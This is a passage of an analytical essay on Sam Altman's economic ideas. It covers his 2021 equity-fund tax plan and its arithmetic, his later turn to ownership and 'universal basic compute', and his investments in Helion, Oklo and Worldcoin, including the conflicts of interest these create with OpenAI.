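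The largest difference is in the economy. In 2022, a recipient who worked less gave up wages, and the country lost some output. If AI does most jobs more cheaply, neither loss is large, and we can learn little from a four-point fall in employment about whether the policy is good. The open questions would be how much money there is to share, who controls it, and what people do when they can't find paid work, rather than when they choose to work a little less.

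### The sum in "Moore's Law for Everything"

In March 2021, four months after the payments started and before the results were in, Altman published an essay about how much money there might be to distribute. He imagined housing, food and education getting cheaper at a pace similar to Moore's law, the observation that chips get about twice as powerful every two years for the same price. He argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so machines that replace it will make products cheaper but also shift income from workers to owners. He therefore wanted government to tax companies and land, where he expected the wealth to collect.

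The tax would go into an American Equity Fund. Each year companies above a certain size would hand over 2.5 per cent of their value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an annual payment, partly in dollars and partly in shares. The sum goes like this:

1. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in ten years, to $100 trillion and $60 trillion.
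2. A 2.5 per cent tax on $160 trillion raises $4 trillion a year.
3. Shared among 250 million adults, that is $16,000 each.
4. Altman assumed the tax itself would cut asset values by 15 per cent, to $136 trillion. The tax then raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 each, which he gave as about $13,500.

The arithmetic is correct, and 250 million is close to the number of adults in the 2020 census. $4 trillion is about what the federal government collected in taxes in 2021.

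Half of the $13,500 payment depends on company and land values doubling in a decade. At 2021 values, with the same 15 per cent discount, each adult would get $6,800. Doubling in a decade takes growth of 7.2 per cent a year. Altman said companies had averaged that over the past century, but admitted that he assumed land values would grow faster than they had historically. *Moore's Law for Everything* also proposed phasing in the tax to make the law easier to pass, reaching the full 2.5 per cent only once GDP had grown by half. That would take about twenty years at 2 per cent real growth a year. Reaching it in ten would take about 4 per cent, so the $13,500 payment depends on AI roughly doubling the growth rate, unless Altman meant GDP before correcting for inflation.

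The promise of falling prices is also hard to apply to land. In the essay, robots build a house for little more than the cost of renting the robots, but on land "you already own". A tenant in a city where land has doubled in price may see little benefit from cheaper construction.

The 15 per cent discount looks too small as well. Suppose a plot earns a steady rent of 5 per cent of its price. If the owner must pay 2.5 per cent of the price in tax every year, a buyer who still wants to earn 5 per cent will offer only two-thirds as much. A drop of just 15 per cent would make sense for an asset that yields about 14 per cent, and very little land does. If all the assets lost a third of their value, the payment would be about $10,700. (That is still a lot of money.)

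The tax poses little danger to investment in land, because owners cannot reduce the amount of land. The danger is greater for companies. At 2.5 per cent a year, the tax would take more than a third of the return of an investor who expects 7 per cent, and today's shareholders would own only half of their company after about 27 years. Altman answered that a company paying in shares keeps the cash it needs for growth, that citizens with shares will want companies to do well, and that the rate must stay far below the rate at which companies grow. This addresses the worry about cash better than the worry about returns. The plan makes much more sense in the economy Altman predicts than in the one he was writing in. If AI makes companies grow by 15 or 20 per cent a year, a 2.5 per cent tax is fairly light, and the phase-in rule delays the full rate until some of that growth has happened.

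Most voters would gain from the plan, so its politics are better than they first look. A couple would receive $27,000 a year, so they would come out ahead on the land tax unless their land (without the house) were worth more than about $1.1 million. Large landowners and shareholders would lose, and they are good at defending themselves. The Constitution would also help them, because it makes Congress divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. A tax on land is the textbook example, so a flat national rate would probably need an amendment. Altman wanted an amendment anyway, because he feared that voters would keep raising the rate.

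### From cash to ownership

Altman was already moving away from cash in May 2024, two months before the study's first papers were published. He suggested "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast, in an interview that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* covers. Each person would own a slice of the computing power behind some future model, and could use it, sell it or give it away. It has to be a slice because, by Altman's later estimate, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so a fixed amount would lose about nine-tenths of its resale value each year.

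By 2025 Altman preferred "Universal Basic Wealth", as eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* calls it. He told the comedian Theo Von that he doubted monthly cheques "would be good for people". Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him saying that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" for himself, because it would make him feel like a participant in something that grows.

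In April 2026 Altman said, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did". The writer Nicolle Weeks quotes his explanation that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", and his alternative, collective ownership of compute, company shares "or something else". His explanation is about the future economy, not the results of his study. He is partly right, because if income keeps moving from workers to owners, a fixed payment won't keep up with the economy as a share would. But in March he had predicted a "forever deflationary world", according to Fortune (2026), and in such a world a fixed payment would buy more every year.

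Weeks objects that compute credits and private schemes could replace people's rights as citizens with dependence on companies, and that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. This is a strong objection to universal basic compute, because the company that issues the credits would also run the machines and set the terms, and OpenAI would gain customers. The best reply is that Altman's 2021 plan proposed legislation with a specific tax rate, and that a public fund holding shares would not depend on the goodwill of any one company.

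OpenAI outlined a proposal for such a fund in its paper of April 6, 2026, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and could pay its returns to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues for the fund on the grounds that wealth goes to those who "own the robots" as labour earns less, so more people should own them. The Decoder points out that OpenAI lists itself among the firms that might end up with too much of the gain. But the paper leaves "policymakers and AI companies" to work out together where the fund's money would come from. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics saw the whole document as cover for "regulatory nihilism". That is harsh, because the paper also raises the idea of new taxes, though such taxes are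 easier to propose before anyone has named a rate.

In June, Stan (2026) explained in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that President Trump was interested in public stakes in AI companies, although no legal mechanism existed for them. In July, Moon (2026) relayed in Engadget a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to an American public fund. The talks were preliminary, and the plan would probably require action by Congress. According to Syzov (2026) in InternetUA, the Financial Times described the gift as partly a way to stay on good terms with the administration. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-off tax of 50 per cent, paid in shares.

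At the $850 billion in Stan's headline, five per cent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or $170 for each of 250 million adults. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each adult would get about $7 annually. Growth and other companies' gifts would add to this, but the 2021 tax would have taken as large a share of every big company within about two years, and then kept taking more.

Altman's switch from income to ownership changes the worldview Hagey describes less than his 2026 remark suggests. His proposed American Equity Fund would already have paid people partly in shares, and he has held since 2016 that people who don't own the machines should get some of the income the machines produce. But the obligation on owners has shrunk from a permanent tax on every large company and all private land to a one-time gift from a few AI firms, on terms those firms would help negotiate.

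## Helion, Oklo and Worldcoin as parts of the plan

Altman believes that intelligence and energy are the two most important inputs to the economy, and that making both cheap will make nearly everything else cheap. He said this most plainly in "The Gentle Singularity", where he expected both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and wrote that with them and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Hagey uses this idea to connect investments that might otherwise seem unrelated. OpenAI would supply the intelligence, while Helion, a fusion company, and Oklo, a fission company, would supply the energy. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency for people who let a machine scan their eyes, would distribute some of the wealth.

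The claim is much stronger for intelligence than for energy. Pay for work makes up more than half of American national income, so machines that could do most work would affect most prices. Americans spend only about 6 per cent of GDP on energy, so free energy would directly save them about that much. Nearly half of a typical electricity bill pays for wires and other delivery costs, which a better power station does little to reduce. Altman therefore has to assume that very cheap power would bring abundance by making new things worth doing, such as desalinating seawater on a vast scale. That is plausible, but we can't estimate how much those new things would be worth from today's spending.

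Some prices could stay high even if both inputs became cheap. Land is the obvious example, as it was in Altman's tax plan. Childcare and nursing consist mostly of people's time, and for decades their prices have risen relative to those of manufactured goods, because carers' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where machines raise output. Robots may eventually change that, though some parents and patients will pay extra for a person. Regulation can also keep things scarce, as when a zoning rule limits the number of homes however cheaply robots can build them. Much of the difficulty falls under "good governance", a condition Altman mentioned in brackets.

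### Helion

Altman brought Helion into Y Combinator as part of his turn to hard tech, and in 2015 he invested in it and became its chairman. In 2021 he put in $375 million of a $500 million round, according to GeekWire. He said in 2023 that he had put all his liquid wealth into Helion and Retro Biosciences, a company working on ageing. He left Helion's board in March 2026 but still owns about a third of the shares, as Stenlund reported in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (2026). Investors valued the company at $15.5 billion in June, so his stake is worth close to $5 billion on paper.

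Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which repel each other unless they are extremely hot. Most fusion projects plan to use the resulting heat to boil water and turn a turbine. Helion wants to skip the steam. Its machine is a long tube with magnets around it, and it works in pulses:

1. At each end of the tube, the machine heats a little gas until it becomes plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Each plasma forms a ring, rather like a smoke ring, that its own magnetic field helps hold together.
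2. Magnets fire the two rings at each other. They collide in the middle and merge, and the energy of their motion turns into heat.
3. Stronger magnets squeeze the merged plasma, making it hotter and denser, and some of the nuclei fuse.
4. The plasma expands and pushes back against the magnetic field. A changing magnetic field drives a current in the coils around it, and that current recharges the capacitors (stores of electric charge) that powered the pulse.

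Helion plans to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with helium-3, a light form of helium. This reaction mostly produces charged particles, which push on the magnetic field, whereas neutrons would pass through it. Helium-3 is extremely rare on Earth, so Helion also has to make its own by fusing deuterium with deuterium.

A simple calculation shows why recovering the electricity matters so much. Suppose each pulse uses 100 units of energy, fusion adds *F* units, and the machine recovers a share *r* of the total. It comes out ahead only if *r* × (100 + *F*) is greater than 100. If it recovers 95 per cent, fusion has to add only about 5 units. At 80 per cent it has to add 25, and at 50 per cent it has to add 100. Very efficient recovery would therefore let Helion succeed with much less fusion than its rivals need. But if the real losses are a bit larger than Helion thinks, the amount of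 fusion it needs rises several times over. (The sum treats all losses alike, which a real machine would not.)

Blum (2026) reported in Fortune in February that Polaris, Helion's prototype, had heated plasma to 150 million degrees Celsius, ten times the temperature of the sun's core. Helion has said that a commercial plant needs about 200 million. The plasma must also be dense enough, and stay hot long enough, for enough nuclei to fuse.

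Helion first said that its Polaris machine might demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than it consumes, as early as 2024. It has since reduced the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", as Neuhauser reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). A machine could meet the new goal while using far more electricity than it produced. Helion says the industry had never defined "net electricity" well, but that is a weak reason to drop the term, since the company could have published its own definition.

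Helion has also softened its promise to Microsoft. In 2023 it agreed to sell Microsoft power from its first commercial plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington, starting in 2028. The plant was to produce at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up. Helion's website now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. According to Siebens, the contract requires Orion to be operating and connected to the grid by the end of 2028. Neuhauser found it unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity.

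Two physicists have questioned whether the machine can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". He also said he was on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. Karl Lackner examined Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which would limit the energy the electrons radiate away. He found that the temperature difference probably wouldn't last in a power plant. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates allow, and that it can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool.

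That reply could be right, and measurements from Polaris would do much to settle the matter. But Helion publishes much less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders have to judge the company mainly by its missed dates.

Helion has secured money and permits faster than it has produced electricity. In June, Washington state granted Orion two licences, one for radioactive materials and one for air emissions, according to Łysoń's *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (2026). In September, after Helion had weakened its wording, investors added $35 million and brought the latest round to $500 million, as Stiffler reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (2026). In October, the federal government announced plans to invest $175 million, partly for the high-voltage electronics that future plants will need. Stenlund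 writes that the government would receive non-voting shares. At the June valuation, these would amount to about 1 per cent of the company. The planned investment is a small example of the partnership between government and private investors that Hagey traces to Altman's father.

### Oklo

Oklo relies on fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, which has supplied commercial electricity since the 1950s. The physics is proven, but Oklo still has to show that it can license and fuel small reactors and build them at a competitive price. Altman became Oklo's chairman in 2015, after it went through Y Combinator.

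Oklo's planned power plant, Aurora, is a fast reactor of up to 75 megawatts, less than a tenth of the output of a typical large reactor. An ordinary reactor uses water to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. A fast reactor keeps the neutrons fast, so it needs more concentrated fuel, but it can also split some of the heavy elements that build up in used fuel. Liquid sodium carries the heat away without slowing the neutrons much, and the heat makes steam for a turbine.

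Oklo's Aurora reactor builds on the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994, and Oklo has the right to use fuel recovered from it, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*. The sodium coolant has drawbacks, since it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

Oklo went public in May 2024 by merging with AltC, a special purpose acquisition company that Altman had co-founded in 2021. Such a company lists on the stock market with cash and no business, then looks for a private company to merge with. The merger brought Oklo about $300 million. Unusually, Altman was both AltC's chief executive and Oklo's chairman. Special purpose acquisition companies disclose conflicts of this kind and let their shareholders vote, but Altman was still looking for a good company to buy while holding a stake in one. Oklo's shares lost about half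 their value on the first day of trading, then rose enormously the next year as investors looked for companies that might power AI.

Altman stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April 2025 so that the company could pursue business with OpenAI more freely. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* notes that he later did the same at Helion. Oklo does not seem to have signed a contract with OpenAI since. It is not on a list, shown in court in May 2026, of companies that Altman had invested in and OpenAI had done business with. Oklo's most prominent customer is Meta, one of OpenAI's rivals.

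By late 2026 Oklo had a working reactor, but it did not make electricity for sale. Groves-1, a small test reactor in Texas, achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in August, less than a year after construction began. The Department of Energy cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, as World Nuclear News reported in *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Oklo will use it to train staff, test equipment and prepare to make radioactive isotopes.

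Aurora is still under construction at Idaho National Laboratory. In June the Department of Energy approved its preliminary safety analysis. This was roughly the third of four steps towards the department's permission, according to Nuclear News' *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026). That permission covers research and demonstration, but commercial reactors need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which rejected Oklo's first application in 2022 because it lacked information. Since October 2026 the commission has let applicants use evidence from the department's demonstration projects, so the Idaho reactor may make later licences easier to get.

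Oklo also plans a 1.2-gigawatt site in Ohio with Meta, which would take sixteen Auroras at full size. In November Oklo (2026) announced contracts for enough fuel to run up to five reactors for several years, with deliveries from 2029 and help from Meta's advance payment. The contracts are progress on a serious bottleneck, but they give little indication of what the electricity will cost.

### Worldcoin, now World

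Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, in 2019 with Alex Blania, who runs it, and Max Novendstern. Altman became its chairman. The founders hoped Worldcoin could one day distribute a worldwide basic income. If AI could imitate people online, such a system would need a way to stop one person from collecting payments under many names.

The company's answer was the Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a football. It photographs a person's irises in infrared light, and software turns the texture of each iris into a long string of ones and zeros called an iris code. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in nearly half their digits, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer, so the system sets a threshold between the two. It compares each new code with all the existing ones and accepts the person only if every difference exceeds that threshold.

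This becomes harder as the system grows, so a scheme meant for all of humanity needs a far lower error rate than a scheme for one country. Suppose the chance that two different people match by accident is one in a trillion. With eight billion people enrolled, each newcomer would be compared with all of them, and the system would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 125.

An accepted person receives a World ID, a secret key on their phone with a matching entry on a public list. When a website requests proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the key belongs to someone on the list without revealing who. The phone also sends a number that stays the same each time the person uses that website, so the website can refuse a second account. Other websites receive different numbers, so they cannot track the person by comparing them.

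Worldcoin launched in July 2023 and gave new users outside the United States 25 of its tokens, worth about $50. Altman and Blania wrote in their launch letter that they hoped the project would eventually show "a potential path to AI-funded UBI". The token rose above $11 in March 2024 and was worth less than a dollar by the end of 2025.

Worldcoin's token was a poor basis for an income. The project fixed the supply at ten billion for the first fifteen years and set aside three-quarters for users, which is less than one token for each person alive. The tokens carry no claim on the profits of OpenAI or any other AI company, so their value depends on what other buyers will pay. OpenResearch could pay its participants because donors and public grants supplied the money. Worldcoin had a way to count recipients and send them payments, but nobody had agreed to fund those payments. Rich countries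 can already count their own citizens reasonably well, so the system would be most useful for a worldwide payment, which is the kind least likely to find a funder.

By May 2025, when the project opened in the United States, Orbs had scanned the eyes of about twelve million people, or about 0.15 per cent of the world's population.

Critics object on privacy grounds that people can change a stolen password but not their irises. Offering tokens makes this worse, since the people most willing to accept them often need the money and find it hard to refuse. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that recruiters in poorer countries had misled people and collected more data than the company acknowledged. World replies that the Orb deletes its images by default, that the system splits each iris code into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations, and that a World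 ID reveals less about a person than a passport does.

Technically this is a good reply, because a website that checks World IDs does learn very little. But it doesn't answer the complaint about consent, and users still have to trust that each Orb does what its maker says. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised this problem of trust in a 2023 essay that was otherwise fairly sympathetic. He also warned that people could sell or rent out their IDs. An Orb can establish that somebody scanned their eyes once, but not that the same person is using the ID now.

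Regulators have mostly sided with the critics. Kenya suspended sign-ups within weeks of the launch, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the project to delete the data it had gathered there, finding that the offer of tokens had undermined people's consent. Spain stopped the scans in March 2024. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same that May, calling the collection of iris images unnecessary and excessive. Brazil banned payment for scans in January 2025. Bavaria's data protection authority, the project's lead regulator in the European Union, ordered World in December 2024 to set up a proper procedure for deleting data, and World appealed. Deletion is especially awkward for this system because a person whose iris data has been completely erased can return to an Orb and enrol as somebody new.

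Worldcoin became World in October 2024, and its main purpose is now to tell people from machines online. In 2025, for example, it began a trial with the dating app Tinder in Japan. This is a more realistic business than a global income, because websites already have a bot problem and might pay to reduce it. Critics are suspicious because Altman runs a company whose software fills the internet with convincing imitations of people, while another of his companies sells a test to detect them. But the bots would exist without OpenAI, and Altman deserves credit for seeing the problem in 2019, well before ChatGPT.

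### Power for OpenAI, and the conflict of interest

Altman first invested in Helion before OpenAI existed, when no AI laboratory needed its own power station. His energy investments became much more closely linked to AI once better models began to require enormous data centres. Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. On that view, the price of energy sets the minimum price of AI, so energy is no longer a separate route to abundance.

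In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Running it at full power would take two hundred plants the size of Orion. In March, OpenAI and Helion had reportedly been discussing 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035 (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). Supplying 5 gigawatts by 2030 would take a hundred Orions within a year or two of the first one reaching full power. Fifty gigawatts is about a tenth of current average US electricity use. These amounts make sense as options on a technology that might work, but OpenAI can't plan this decade's data centres around them.

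Selling power to AI companies might still help everyone else eventually. These companies can pay in advance and will accept a high price for steady power, so they may finance the expensive early plants from which manufacturers learn to build cheaper ones, much as early buyers of solar panels did. Meanwhile, data centres compete with households for electricity, which can raise the prices Altman set out to lower.

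The arrangement also creates the conflict of interest that Hagey raises in her book. Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI but owns large parts of companies that do business with it. He gains about 33 cents of every dollar that an OpenAI contract adds to Helion's value, but OpenAI's investors would bear the cost if OpenAI overpaid. A court document from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put Altman's holdings in such companies at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). These included about $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences.

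Altman's defence is that he recuses himself. He testified in May that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", and that he had stayed out of both sides of a 2024 agreement between OpenAI and Helion. He also said, according to GeekWire, that OpenAI has never bought power from Helion and that the agreement only gave it the opportunity to do so later. Some of the overlaps are also trivial. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million.

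Recusal at the end of a negotiation does not undo earlier influence. Altman also testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He was then Helion's chairman and largest individual investor. He said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, and until March he did that work while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy. His colleagues would have known that he believed in Helion, whether or not he was present for the vote.

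The House Oversight Committee has asked OpenAI for documents on how it handles such conflicts, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into them before OpenAI goes public. Musk lost his case, but the verdict did not establish whether buying from Helion would be a good deal for OpenAI. In June, OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing, as Grinstein reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026).

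The conflict of interest arises partly because the investments fit together so well. Someone who sincerely believed that intelligence and energy were the two inputs that mattered would invest in both, and the AI company would then need what the energy company hoped to sell. He would also be badly placed to judge whether Helion's electricity was worth the price, which is a good reason to leave that judgement to people with no stake in Helion.
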